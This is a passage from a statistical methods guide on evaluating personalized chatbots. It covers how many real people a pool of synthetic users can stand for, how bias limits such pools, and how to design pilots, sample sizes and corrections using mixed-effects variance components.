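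Grouping users by how common their preferences are avoids relying on demographics, but it is harder with real users than with simulated ones because real users' judgments are noisy. If one judgment in five goes against a person's lasting preference, about 6% of people who fully share the majority's taste will disagree with the majority in at least three of five judgments. An evaluator would label them as minority users, and the system would seem to serve them badly if it were scored on the same noisy judgments. Using some of each person's judgments to assign groups and the rest to evaluate the system prevents the same noise from affecting both steps.

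## How many people a pool of synthetic users can stand for

Recruiting 196 people who use a screen reader may take weeks, while a language model can generate 10,000 synthetic ones in an afternoon. A developer may learn as much from these synthetic users as from several hundred real people, or only as much as from five, and can't determine which from the size of the pool.

Researchers create synthetic users in three main ways:

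| Construction | Where the preferences come from |
|---|---|
| Persona prompt | A language model reads a description of a person, usually an invented one, and responds as that person might |
| Combination of reward models | A formula mixes the scores of several models that predict which responses people prefer |
| Simulation of a recorded person | A language model reads a real person's profile or past answers and predicts that person's next answer |

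Any pool of synthetic users may lack variety. If its users are near copies of one another, adding more of them provides almost no new information. A pool may also be biased, meaning its users differ from real people in a consistent direction. Enlarging a biased pool makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### A thousand users from ten reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built a benchmark from 10,402 open-ended prompts, with eight responses to each from leading models of the time. Ten existing reward models scored every response. A simulated user is a set of ten weights that add up to 1:

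user's score = weight 1 × score from reward model 1 + … + weight 10 × score from reward model 10

Suppose one reward model scores a personalized response 10 points above the generic one, and another scores it 6 points below. A simulated user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for these models gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2 points. If the other eight models give differences between these two, no weighting can produce a user who gains more than 10 points or loses more than 6. If none of the ten models' scores depends on how a table sounds when software reads it aloud, no simulated user's preferences will depend on it either.

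Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random, and a setting controls how evenly they are spread over the ten models. In the main experiments, most users depend largely on one or two models. A user's squared weights add up to 0.7 on average, about the same as for a user with 82% of the weight on one model and 18% on another (a calculation not in the paper).

With random weights, 1,000 users will have 1,000 different sets of preferences. But anyone who knows how the ten models score two responses can work out every user's preference between them. The average benefit over unlimited users is the average of ten benefit scores, one from each reward model.

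If the ten reward models were a random sample of human tastes, the error variance from the choice of users would be U/10, where U is the variance in benefit across users, however many users the benchmark simulated. If benefit had an SD of 10 points across users, the typical error would be 3.2 points, the same as in a thorough test of ten people. The pool probably represents fewer than ten people, because the reward models build on a few popular language models and Zollo and colleagues selected them for doing well on the same public test, so they are likely to be more alike than ten strangers.

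### Personas that agree too much

Preferences still vary far more across the mixtures than across persona prompts. Zollo and colleagues had one reward model score the responses on behalf of 1,000 personas from a public collection. A single response won a majority of votes on nearly 90% of prompts with the personas and about half with the mixtures. At least five of the eight responses were the favorite of at least one synthetic user on about 30% of prompts with the personas and 60% with the mixtures.

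More disagreement is not necessarily more realistic, and no people voted on these prompts. Zollo and colleagues did compare their synthetic users' answers to opinion questions with those of the American public. The distribution of answers matched the public's somewhat better than those of four older language models did. But for the groups in the main results, the lead over the best of the four was only 0.005 to 0.024, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

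Inventing profiles with a language model also reduces variety. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) compared profiles invented by one model with profiles that another model summarized from people's posts on Bluesky, a social network. The invented profiles were largely homogeneous and concentrated on fewer kinds of people. Models fine-tuned on data generated from the Bluesky profiles predicted real users' likes better in 13 of 15 comparisons. The invented profiles came from repeating a prompt with different random seeds, a deliberately simple method, so a more careful design could probably do better. The Bluesky profiles describe only people who post there, who may be varied without being representative.

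Real profiles don't guarantee varied behavior either. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their returning participants, giving it that participant's demographics, stated values and wishes for how AI should behave. The simulated participants' messages were still much more alike than the real participants' messages. On every subject, more than 90% of simulated pairs were above a similarity level that fewer than 10% of human pairs exceeded. The gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. The profiles were as varied as the participants, so the similarity must have come from how the model played them.

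### The most a biased pool can be worth

Let b be the bias, meaning the difference between the average score in an unlimited pool of synthetic users and the average among people. Let σ be the SD of one user's score, and suppose that it is the same for both. The expected squared error of an average over n users is then

synthetic users: b² + σ²/n

real users: σ²/n

Adding synthetic users shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves b² unchanged. An unlimited pool is as accurate as N real users when σ²/N = b², which gives

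real users that a pool can stand for, at most = σ²/b²

With a bias of 5 points and an SD of 25, the limit is 625/25 = 25 people. Most of that value comes from the first hundred synthetic users:

| Synthetic users | Expected squared error | Equivalent number of real users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 | 7 |
| 100 | 25 + 6.25 = 31.25 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 25 + 0.625 = 25.625 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 25 | 25 |

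The standard error doesn't measure bias. With 1,000 synthetic users it is 0.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.5 points on either side of an estimate that is 5 points off. The limit on how many people the pool can stand for rises to 156 if the bias is 2 points and falls to 6 if the bias is 10.

Bias matters to a personalization evaluation when it affects benefit scores. If synthetic users rate every response 10 points too high, the error cancels out, but errors that favor one side distort the scores. In the ChatGPT memory experiment, the model judge chose the response with memory 67% of the time on pairs where users chose it 45% of the time. An estimate of that 45% based on unlimited verdicts from the judge would be about as accurate as one based on five votes from randomly chosen users (a calculation not in the paper).

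Detecting a benefit of 2 points takes at least 196 users when the SD is 10. A synthetic pool could match the accuracy of those 196 real people only if its bias were below 10/√196, or about 0.7 points.

### Measuring the limit in survey respondents

Two studies have used questions that people had already answered to measure how many people a language model can stand for. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) looks for the number of simulated answers at which the error bars start to mislead. Suppose 40% of students can solve a math problem, but 60% of the students a model simulates can. With five simulated answers, the interval around the average is wide enough to usually include 40%. With a thousand, it is narrow and close to 60%, so it excludes 40%. By the formula above, this model is worth 0.24/0.04 = 6 students on this problem.

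For a new problem, nobody knows the 40%, so the method finds the turning point from similar questions with known human answers. For each question, it builds intervals from the first simulated answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and checks whether each interval includes the human average. It then picks the largest number of answers at which the intervals still miss the average on few enough questions. The method widens each interval by a fixed factor and corrects the final figure for this. Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call center that connects every caller to one of a fixed group of people. Ten thousand calls give a very good idea of what that group thinks but don't add anyone to it.

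Synthetic users generated by GPT-4o could stand for about 58 people on 385 questions from American opinion surveys, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 school math questions, none of the models could stand for more than about 20 students. A model that is a passable substitute for people on opinion surveys can therefore be a poor one on school math.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use a more direct measure. They ask a model to estimate what percentage of a population chose each answer, and then calculate

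worth in respondents = variance of one person's answer / model's mean squared error

with both quantities averaged over many questions. This is σ²/b² again, with the squared bias averaged across questions. On 961 questions from seven older survey programs, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best and GPT-6 Astra was next, at 21. An error that size is typically about 10 percentage points on a question that splits people 60 to 40 (a calculation not in the paper). Assuming that every answer was equally popular was worth 4 respondents, and using another country's result for the same question was worth 10.

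The two studies' figures aren't on quite the same scale. Huang and colleagues used unusually wide intervals, which allow more simulated answers to be used before the intervals miss, so GPT-4o's figure of 58 doesn't mean that it outperforms newer models with a figure of 23.

Models may also have seen the older surveys in training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from one famous American survey, but between 13 and 79 in the other six survey programs. To rule out memorization, Bang and colleagues added 250 questions from polls conducted after all the models had been trained. On these questions, the range was 7 to 49 respondents, which was higher than before. This is probably because the new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

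The figure of 23 is also an average, and results vary widely between questions. The best model beat 23 respondents on three-quarters of the questions, but the tenth of questions where it did worst accounted for half of its squared error. A developer can't tell in advance whether a new question belongs to that tenth.

### Why more models don't help much

Sixteen models combined with the best possible weights were worth 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone, even though their individual worths added up to 207. Combining them helped so little because they make the same mistakes. If two equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies their worth by 2/(1 + ρ). This doubles the worth when the errors are uncorrelated, but adds only 11% when the correlation is 0.8.

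Agreement between models is weak evidence that their estimates are right. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Simulating a panel of sixteen personas with one model did not consistently beat asking it for a single direct estimate. A pool of 10,000 personas run on one model probably has the same weakness, since the model's errors about people will affect every persona. Adding real answers to other questions in the same survey improved the estimates much more than adding models did, which is a reason to combine data from real people with simulation.

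These studies measured opinions, so a model may not stand for exactly 25 people in a test of chatbot memory. The same form of limit applies, but evaluators have to measure the bias again for each kind of judgment.

### Predicting a particular person

A model can estimate a population's average fairly well without capturing much about any one member. Suppose people rate a response that includes a table at 60 on average, but Ana rates it 80 and Ben rates it 40. A simulation that predicts 60 for everyone gets the average exactly right and is only 20 points off for Ana and Ben, but it can't help an assistant decide which of them should get a table.

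Ahn and colleagues compared language-model simulations of people whose answers had been recorded with a baseline that ignored the individual and predicted the average of other people's answers to the same question. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets. In Twin-2K-500, the survey with repeated answers, it scored 75.6 out of 100 and the language model scored 72.7. Of 52 earlier papers that applied such simulations, only six had compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions, and none had reported this baseline.

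The repeated answers show how much the model could have predicted. A person's own answer from a few weeks earlier recovered 58% of the person-by-item variance (lasting tastes about particular questions), while the language model recovered about 10%. The model recovered about a third of the variance in people's general tendency to answer high or low, but that variance was much smaller.

The model did use the information about each person. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions between participants in another dataset, the model's already low accuracy in telling people apart almost disappeared. Its accuracy depended on whether the profile was relevant to the question. The model recovered about a quarter of the lasting differences in taste on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on 29 unrelated questions, although people differed about as much on those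 (shares calculated from the published components). A profile with someone's age, job and politics may therefore help predict their views on taxes but be almost useless for predicting whether they like bullet points.

Simulated answers were also too similar to one another in three of the four datasets, where their typical SD was between 49% and 63% of the human SD. In the fourth, it was 99%. A developer who uses synthetic users to plan a study of real ones could therefore recruit too few people. If the true SD of benefit is 10 points and the simulation shrinks it to 5.8, in the same proportion as it shrank the SD of answers in Twin-2K-500, the minimum for detecting a benefit of 2 points will appear to be 66 users instead of 196.

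In one dataset, fine-tuning the model on people's answers raised the typical SD from 63% to 93% of the human figure, but the model's recovery of particular tastes fell by more than half. A realistic amount of disagreement therefore doesn't show that the right simulated users are disagreeing.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a similar gap between overall accuracy and accuracy about individuals. Six models that simulated the Twin-2K-500 participants were 68 to 72% accurate over 17 tasks, but most correlations between simulated and real answers to a given question were below 0.30. The models' answers were also more rational than people's. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario that tests whether they would rather risk harm by doing nothing. In the simulations with published rates, between 0.2% and 9.4% of synthetic users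 refused. An unlimited pool of these users would estimate the human refusal rate about as accurately as between one and two real respondents (a calculation not in the paper).

### Four systems and the people they learned from

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is the most useful test of synthetic users for personalization, because people and simulations judged the same systems. The human part came first. The 530 returning participants each compared four versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model:

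- The generic version had no information about the participants.
- The prompted version received either the participant's demographics or a summary of their preferences in its instructions, and for half of the participants it used a larger model.
- The pooled version had gone through further training on the ratings that all 1,500 original participants gave in 2023.
- The individual version had the same training, plus ten learned input tokens that represented the participant.

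Participants had four conversations with each version. As in 2023, one was on any subject, one on their values and one on something controversial. The fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which the training data had not covered. In each round, they sent the same message to all four versions, chose the best response, continued the conversations, and then ranked and rated them.

| Version | Chosen after the first response | Final rating compared with generic (points) |
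|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Telling the model about the user made it perform worse than telling it nothing, at least with these fairly small models and simple instructions. Much of the difference was due to length, because people strongly favored longer responses. First responses averaged 262 characters from the prompted version, 306 from the generic one and 355 from the two with further training. The individual version still had an advantage over the generic one after adjusting for length.

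The gain from individual over pooled training was small and fragile. Ratings were 1.46 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The amount people said they would pay per week was 10 cents higher, which narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. The difference in how often people ranked each version first was well within chance. The analysis of the ratings had a random intercept for each participant but no random slope. If people's true differences between the two versions have an SD of 10 points, including a random slope would raise the standard error from about 0.67 to 0.77, and the 1.46-point gain would also fall just short of significance (a calculation not in the paper).

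People's tastes had probably not changed enough to explain the small gain. When people were shown the wishes for AI behavior they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest instead that pooled training may already adapt to individuals indirectly, because people who ask about similar things tend to want similar responses.

### The same experiment with simulated participants

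GPT-4o then simulated each participant in two ways. In one, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four versions before ranking them.

Both simulations closely reproduced the overall result, with a typical error of 0.010 to 0.012 in their estimates of how often each version would rank first. If these estimates are ordinary probabilities, the first choices in 1,300 to 1,900 human rankings would have errors of that size by chance (a calculation not in the paper). For this comparison, the simulation could therefore stand for hundreds of people, far more than the two dozen in the survey study.

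That success may not extend to other systems. Simulated participants favored longer, more specific and more flattering responses about as much as people did, and the versions with further training gave responses that had more of all three qualities. A judge with no knowledge of individuals could get most of the order right from length alone. Comparing the individual and pooled versions is a harder test because their responses were equally long. The simulation that read people's own conversations wrongly ranked the pooled version above the individual one. The simulation that held its own conversations ranked them correctly, but the gap was so small that this could have been luck.

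Agreement on individual rankings was much lower:

| Ranking compared with the participant's own | Average rank correlation | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| Simulation with its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Simulation that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Ranking based on the participant's ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people were with themselves within one session. Even when given exactly what a person had read, the simulation picked that person's favorite only 15 percentage points more often than chance. People's own ratings identified their favorite 44 points more often than chance.

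Position bias explains some of the difference between the good overall result and the poor individual ones. In the simulation with its own conversations, the version shown first was ranked best 44.9% of the time, and the one shown last 7.2%. Because the order was random, the bias favored no version on average, but it added a lot of noise to each ranking. Averaging several rankings of the same conversations in different orders would remove much of this noise, but it wouldn't give the model any more information about the person.

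The simulated participants also had different conversations, so replacing the users changed the sample of items as well. They tended to talk about remote work and universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration. Another model rated how much users flattered the assistant on a scale from 1 to 10, and the simulated participants scored 3.4, compared with 1.2 for people. The assistant in turn was noticeably more opinionated with the simulated participants.

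Simulated users could hide a harm that builds up during a conversation. With people, a more flattering message from either side led to more flattery from the other. With simulated participants, the assistant became less flattering after the user flattered it. A developer who tested only with simulated users might therefore conclude that escalating flattery corrects itself.

Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt and GPT-4o, which was an old model by the time these results appeared. Newer models estimate opinion poll results better, so they may do better here too. But paying all 530 participants in the human study cost only about £5,500 before fees, at £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes.

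### What synthetic users are good for

The designer of a synthetic user specifies its preferences, so an evaluator can check whether a system has learned them correctly. With real people, the evaluator sees only noisy judgments and never observes the true preferences. If a simulated user wants no more than three sentences and the assistant has stored "likes detail" in its memory, the memory is wrong, and the evaluator doesn't need to retest the user to confirm it.

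Zollo and colleagues make this case for their benchmark and do not claim that its users faithfully copy people. They compare it to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs on which programs must tell 120 breeds of dog apart. Few people need a program that does this, but methods that improved performance on this task also improved performance on others.

Known preferences also allow tests that would be awkward with people. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues gave a chatbot examples of responses the user disliked and falsely labeled them as favorites, to see how much correct labels mattered. In another, the chatbot searched 10,000 earlier synthetic users, with 50 prompts each, for ones similar to the current user. Collecting that much feedback from people would take over 8,000 hours at a minute per prompt.

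The chatbot did slightly better with examples from similar users than with unrelated examples from the user's own history. The lack of variety among the synthetic users probably helped. When most users depend on one or two of the same ten reward models, a pool of 10,000 contains many near copies of any new user. A close match may be much harder to find among real people.

Synthetic users are also well suited to showing that a failure is possible. For example, the single simulated user with rare preferences showed that the method with the best average accuracy can fail.

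### When persona tests can rank systems

During development, a team often only needs to know which of two versions is better. Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that replacing people with personas in such a test is equivalent to changing the population while keeping the rules the same, if and only if two conditions hold. The method under test must receive only the overall score, not the individual votes, and the score must depend only on what the developer submitted, not on who made it or how. Under these conditions, switching to personas is like moving the test from New York to Jakarta.

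The first condition takes some care in personalization, because a system that adapts to users needs their feedback. The developer can treat learning from that feedback as part of the submitted system, but shouldn't tune the system on particular personas' votes and then report those personas' average as the result.

A fair test can still give the wrong answer. People in Jakarta may prefer a different version from people in New York, and the proof does not show that personas and people will agree. A judge that prefers its own model family's writing style also satisfies the second condition, because it responds only to the text it is given.

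Kang also derives how many independent evaluations are enough to tell two versions apart. If scores follow a bell curve with the same SD for both versions, it is sufficient to have

evaluations per version = 4 × (SD of one evaluation / difference between versions)² × ln(1 / accepted chance of error)

With an SD of 25 points and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 300 evaluations for a difference of 5 points and 1,900 for a difference of 2. A team can run either number with personas. But the formula then uses the difference measured on personas, which equals the difference among people plus a bias. If people prefer version A by 1.5 points and the personas' bias favors version B by 2, the personas will prefer B by 0.5 points. In that case 1,900 evaluations will probably be inconclusive, and 100,000 will give convincing but wrong evidence that B is better.

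Personas rank two versions correctly only if their bias is smaller than the real difference between the versions or favors the better one. A team can judge how likely that is by running personas on pairs of versions that people have already compared. If the persona and human results have typically differed by 2 points, a 5-point lead among personas is a good reason to try that version on people next, but a 1-point lead is weak evidence of which version people would prefer.

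## Choosing a sampling design with a decision study

So far the calculations have started from known variances, such as a user variance of 100. A developer planning a real study has to estimate them first. With estimates from a small pilot, a decision study lets the developer compare designs before paying for one. The procedure is:

1. State the claim and the population it covers.
2. Set the smallest benefit that would matter.
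3. Run a pilot with real users.
4. Estimate the variance components with a mixed-effects model.
5. Predict the error of several designs that the budget allows.
6. Choose one and recruit users for it.
7. Report the design, the components and their uncertainty.

The claim determines which differences count as error. Researchers should base the smallest benefit of interest on the decision that depends on the study. If only a gain of at least 2 points would justify memory's running costs and privacy risks, the study has to be able to detect a 2-point gain. Researchers who skip this step can end up reporting differences that are too small for their benchmark to detect reliably. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers and found a median of 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and the usual number of items, the smallest difference that could be distinguished from noise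 ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across the four item sets in Anand's study.

### A pilot that separates the sources

Suppose 40 users take part in a pilot. Each compares personalized and generic responses to ten prompts that everyone shares and to ten prompts of their own. A week later, 20 of them return and judge half of the same pairs again. Three outside raters also judge 100 of the pairs. The users provide 1,000 benefit scores, which the developer can describe with this model:

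benefit score = average + user + prompt + user-by-prompt + user-by-session + noise

The model treats these effects as unrelated, so two scores vary together only because of the effects they have in common. Comparing different kinds of pairs therefore isolates each component (the numbers are illustrative):

| Pair of scores | Effects in common | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same user, different prompts, different sessions | User | 80 |
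| Same user, different prompts, same session | User, user-by-session | 100 |
| Different users, same prompt | Prompt | 25 |
| Same user, same prompt, different sessions | User, prompt, user-by-prompt | 605 |
| A score with itself | All of them, plus noise | 1,025 |

The user-by-session variance is 100 − 80 = 20. The user-by-prompt variance is 605 − 80 − 25 = 500, and the noise is 1,025 − 605 − 20 = 400. In a study with one session per user, the variances give the components in the running example: U = 80 + 20 = 100, I = 25 and R = 500 + 400 = 900.

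A pilot without shared prompts can't separate the prompt variance from the user-by-prompt variance, and one without a second session can't separate lasting differences from noise and the effects of the day. Neither problem affects the predicted error of a study in which each user has their own prompts and a single session, because the formula for that error uses only the sums of the variances the pilot can't separate. The full pilot is for developers who haven't settled on a design or who want to make claims about particular users.

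The users' own prompts are a check on the shared ones. Researchers often write shared prompts to show the benefit of memory, and people may benefit less on their own prompts. If the average or the variances differ between the two kinds of prompt, the developer should plan the main study using the figures for the kind it will use.

In the second session, users should see the stored responses again, not new ones. In their five-day experiment, Akbulut and colleagues updated the memory chatbot's summary of past sessions every night. A new response from such a system draws on more information, so a change in a user's score may reflect a better response rather than inconsistency in the user's ratings.

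The outside raters matter only if the main study will use outsiders. Disagreement among the three on the same pair shows how much individual raters vary, and the gap between their average and the user's own score shows the error they share. These scores need a separate model with terms for rater and pair. If language models do the rating, the developer should check that repeated calls produce new judgments. The service Anand used at first returned stored answers for 99.8% of repeated calls, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

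To estimate the components, Kishore uses lme4, a package for the statistical language R. For the users' scores in the pilot, the model would be:

`benefit ~ session + prompt_kind + (1|user) + (1|prompt) + (1|user:prompt) + (1|user:session)`

Each term in parentheses is a random effect, and the software reports its variance. The first two terms allow for shifts between sessions and between kinds of prompt that affect all users. Because benefit scores are differences between two systems, the user term corresponds to the random slope in a model of the original ratings. The method also works when some ratings are missing. When Kishore deleted 3% of the artificial ratings at random, no variance component changed by more than 0.001.

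### How far to trust the pilot

Estimated variance components have sampling error, which Brennan saw as the "Achilles heel" of the theory, according to *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*. The number of users limits how well a pilot can estimate the SD of benefit, however many prompts each user judges. The table assumes that true benefits follow a bell curve and that the pilot measures them without noise. Its last column shows what the interval implies for a pilot that finds an SD of 10 when a benefit of 2 points matters.

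| Users in the pilot | 95% interval for the SD, as a multiple of the estimate | Minimum users for the main study |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 to 3.7 | About 60 to 2,700 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | About 90 to 650 |
| 40 | 0.8 to 1.3 | About 130 to 320 |
| 100 | 0.9 to 1.2 | About 150 to 260 |

The same problem affects any facet with few levels. In Kishore's artificial data, the variance between 120 pieces of writing was 1.09, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.46. The variance between the three language models that rated them was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136, so the upper end was about 200 times the lower end.

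*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them, estimated the variance between users from only four personas. A language model played a student, an office manager who writes fiction, a lawyer and a widowed retiree in 800 conversations with eight chatbots. Differences between these personas made up 3.1% of the variance that remained after accounting for the chatbot and the type of conversation. Singh and colleagues had decided in advance to call the persona negligible only if its SD was below 15% of the residual SD. The persona's SD was 20% of the residual SD, so they reported it as a minor component and did not treat the result as proof that the persona makes no difference. They also warned that four personas are few for such an estimate.

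If the four personas were a random sample of users, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 30% (a calculation not in the paper). Each persona already had 200 conversations, so adding more per persona would hardly narrow that range. The persona term shows only whether some personas get higher scores from all chatbots. The model has no persona-by-chatbot term to show whether some personas get higher scores from particular chatbots, which is the component that matters for ranking chatbots.

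In a small pilot, subtracting the noise from the variance of the users' averages can also by chance give a negative estimate of the user variance, even though a variance can't be negative. With the illustrative components, this would happen in about a quarter of pilots with ten users and five prompts each, although the true user variance is 100. Software such as lme4 reports zero in these cases, and a developer who took the zero literally would conclude that a handful of users is enough.

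Suppose the averages of ten users in a pilot have a variance of 180, and noise is estimated to contribute 185. Subtracting the noise gives an estimated user variance of −5. But the 95% interval for the 180 extends to about 600, so the true user variance could be as high as 415, an SD of about 20 points. The pilot was therefore too small to estimate the SD.

It is safer to plan for a larger variance than the pilot found. With 40 pilot users, recruiting 24% more people than the pilot estimate implies still leaves about a one-in-five chance that the study is too small. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in chatbots, similarly assumed a correlation of 0.20 between each participant's five ratings, well above its pilot estimate. It then simulated 2,000 studies at each candidate size and accepted a size if all 21 average ratings had a margin of error of at most 0.30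 points in about 95% of the simulations. Simulation is useful when a design is too irregular for a simple formula.

Another option is to recruit users in waves and recalculate the sample size once the first users' scores are available. Medical researchers call this an internal pilot. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that nobody has established how early the interim estimate becomes stable enough to use. The recalculation should use only the variance. Stopping as soon as the average benefit looks significant would produce too many false positives.

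### When the score is a choice

Many evaluations record only which response the user preferred. If a share p of all choices favors the personalized response, a single choice scored 1 or 0 has a variance of p × (1 − p). This variance is the sum of U, I and R, so I + R equals p × (1 − p) − U.

The gambling task that Baker and colleagues reanalyzed shows how to find U from choices. In that task, 504 people each picked 100 cards, and 54% of the picks came from the two decks that paid better. People's individual shares had an SD of 0.16, and single choices by the same person had an SD of 0.47. Removing the noise gives

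SD across people = √(0.16² − 0.47²/100) = 0.15

The calculation treats all 100 choices as interchangeable, but people mostly picked from the bad decks at first and from the good decks later. An assistant that learns during the study could cause a similar change in preferences. In that case, the developer should add prompt order to the model, or the early and late results may cancel out.

The variance of a choice also depends on its average. It is 0.25 when users are evenly split and 0.09 when 90% prefer one response, so variance components from a pilot of one system may not fit a much better one. A logistic mixed model avoids this by estimating the components in logits, though it may change the share of variance given to small components. When Messing refitted an analysis of MMLU this way, differences between questions were still the largest source of variance, but the share due to prompt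 wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. For a claim about the percentage of choices, the ordinary components are easier to use, and the logistic model can serve as a check. Kishore recommends a similar check with an ordinal model for short rating scales when many scores are at the top or bottom.

### The cheapest number of prompts per user

When each user brings their own prompts, the error variance of the average benefit is (U + (I + R)/n_i)/n_u. The budget pays for n_u users, each of whom costs a fixed amount plus the cost of n_i items. Let c_u be the cost of recruiting and preparing a user, and c_i the cost of an item. Multiplying the error variance by the budget gives

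(U + (I + R)/n_i) × (c_u + c_i × n_i) = U × c_u + (I + R) × c_i + U × c_i × n_i + (I + R) × c_u/n_i

The first two terms on the right don't depend on the number of items. The third grows with it and the fourth shrinks, while their product stays the same. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so

cheapest number of items per user = √[(cost per user / cost per item) × (I + R)/U]

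*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* gives the equivalent formula for medical trials in which each therapist treats several patients. Therapists take the place of users in that formula.

If a user costs 10 and an item costs 0.5, the illustrative components give √(20 × 9.25), or about 14 items per user. Each user then costs 17 including items, so a budget of 5,000 covers 294 users. The table compares this design with two others at the same budget.

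| Design | Users | Standard error (points) | Detectable average benefit (points) | Reliability of one user's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 own prompts per user | 294 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| 50 own prompts per user | 142 | 0.91 | 2.6 | 0.84 |
| 50 shared prompts | 142 | 1.15 | 3.2 | 0.85 |

The first design is best for a claim about the average user, and the others are better for telling users apart. Fifty is close to the best number of shared prompts at these prices, so a developer who gives everyone the same prompts can't detect a benefit much smaller than 3.2 points. If the smallest benefit of interest is 2 points, even the first design falls slightly short, because detecting that would take 326 users and a budget of about 5,550.

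The exact number of prompts per user isn't critical. With either 7 or 28, a study on the same budget of 5,000 could detect a difference of 2.2 points. If the pilot's estimate of U is four times too high, the formula gives half as many prompts as it should, which does little harm. The same error has a much larger effect on the estimated number of users needed.

The developer could also spread the 14 prompts over two sessions on different days, which would cut the user-by-session variance from 20 to 10. For estimating the average benefit, the second session is worth paying for only if bringing a user back costs less than about 1.1, roughly a ninth of the cost of recruiting someone new. The second session is worth much more for claims about lasting differences between users.

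When a design has more facets, a computer can compare every combination. Messing did this for a safety benchmark in which language models judge responses, plotting the predicted error of 360 designs against their cost. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. At the original cost, using fewer items and a greater variety of judges reduced the error by 9%. These results depend on which judges and wordings the pilot included, so Messing recommends using the method as a diagnostic tool, not a mechanical rule.

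### Sampling by group and reweighting

In a stratified sample, the developer divides the population into groups and decides how many users to recruit from each. If the numbers don't match the population, the overall average needs weights:

average benefit = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × group's average)

error variance = sum over groups of (share² × variance of users' averages in the group / users tested in the group)

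Suppose 2% of users rely on a screen reader, and the developer recruits 196 of them and 196 other users. If the first group loses 3 points on average and the second gains 2, the plain average of all 392 is −0.5. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives the correct population average, 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 3 = 1.9. If the SD is 10 in both groups, this weighted average is about as precise as the plain average of a random sample of 204 users, so the developer has in effect recruited almost 190 extra users to learn about one small group.

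Stratifying in proportion to the population doesn't reduce precision, but it usually improves it only slightly. In the earlier example, a fifth of users were enthusiasts who gained 6 points, while everyone else gained 1. The difference between the groups accounts for 4 units of variance. If the total user variance is 100, fixing enthusiasts at a fifth of the sample reduces the minimum from 196 users to 189.

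The same weights can correct a sample of volunteers, but only if the volunteers within each group benefit about as much as people who didn't volunteer.

### Correcting synthetic scores with real ones

A biased synthetic pool can substitute for only a limited number of people, but its scores can still be useful alongside real ones. Prediction-powered inference measures the bias with a small group of real users and subtracts it from the pool's average.

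Suppose 200 real users gain 1.5 points on average, and a model that simulates each of them from their profile predicts a gain of 4.0. The model also simulates 10,000 subscribers who didn't take part, and predicts an average gain of 4.6 for them. On the real users, the predictions were 2.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all subscribers is 4.6 − 2.5 = 2.1. The general formula is

estimate = real users' average + weight × (predicted average in the pool − predicted average for the real users)

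The example uses a weight of 1. A smaller weight is better when the predictions are poor, and a weight of 0 ignores them. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased.

This works only if the real users and the profiles in the pool come from the same population. A company could use the profiles of randomly chosen subscribers, but not personas invented by a language model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model must not have been trained on the data in either sample.

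How many real users this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and real benefit across people. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with a large pool,

real users needed with predictions / real users needed without them ≈ 1 − ρ²

Because the correlation is squared, weak predictions save very little. If a study would otherwise need 196 users, the formula gives:

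| Correlation between predicted and real benefit | Real users needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 189 |
| 0.44 | 159 |
| 0.7 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 38 |

Current simulations of particular people are near the top of this table. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. Over 164 outcomes, the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers averaged 0.197. The predictions scored 75% on a common accuracy measure, but random answers scored 63%. A developer should therefore ask for the correlation across people before relying on a simulation.

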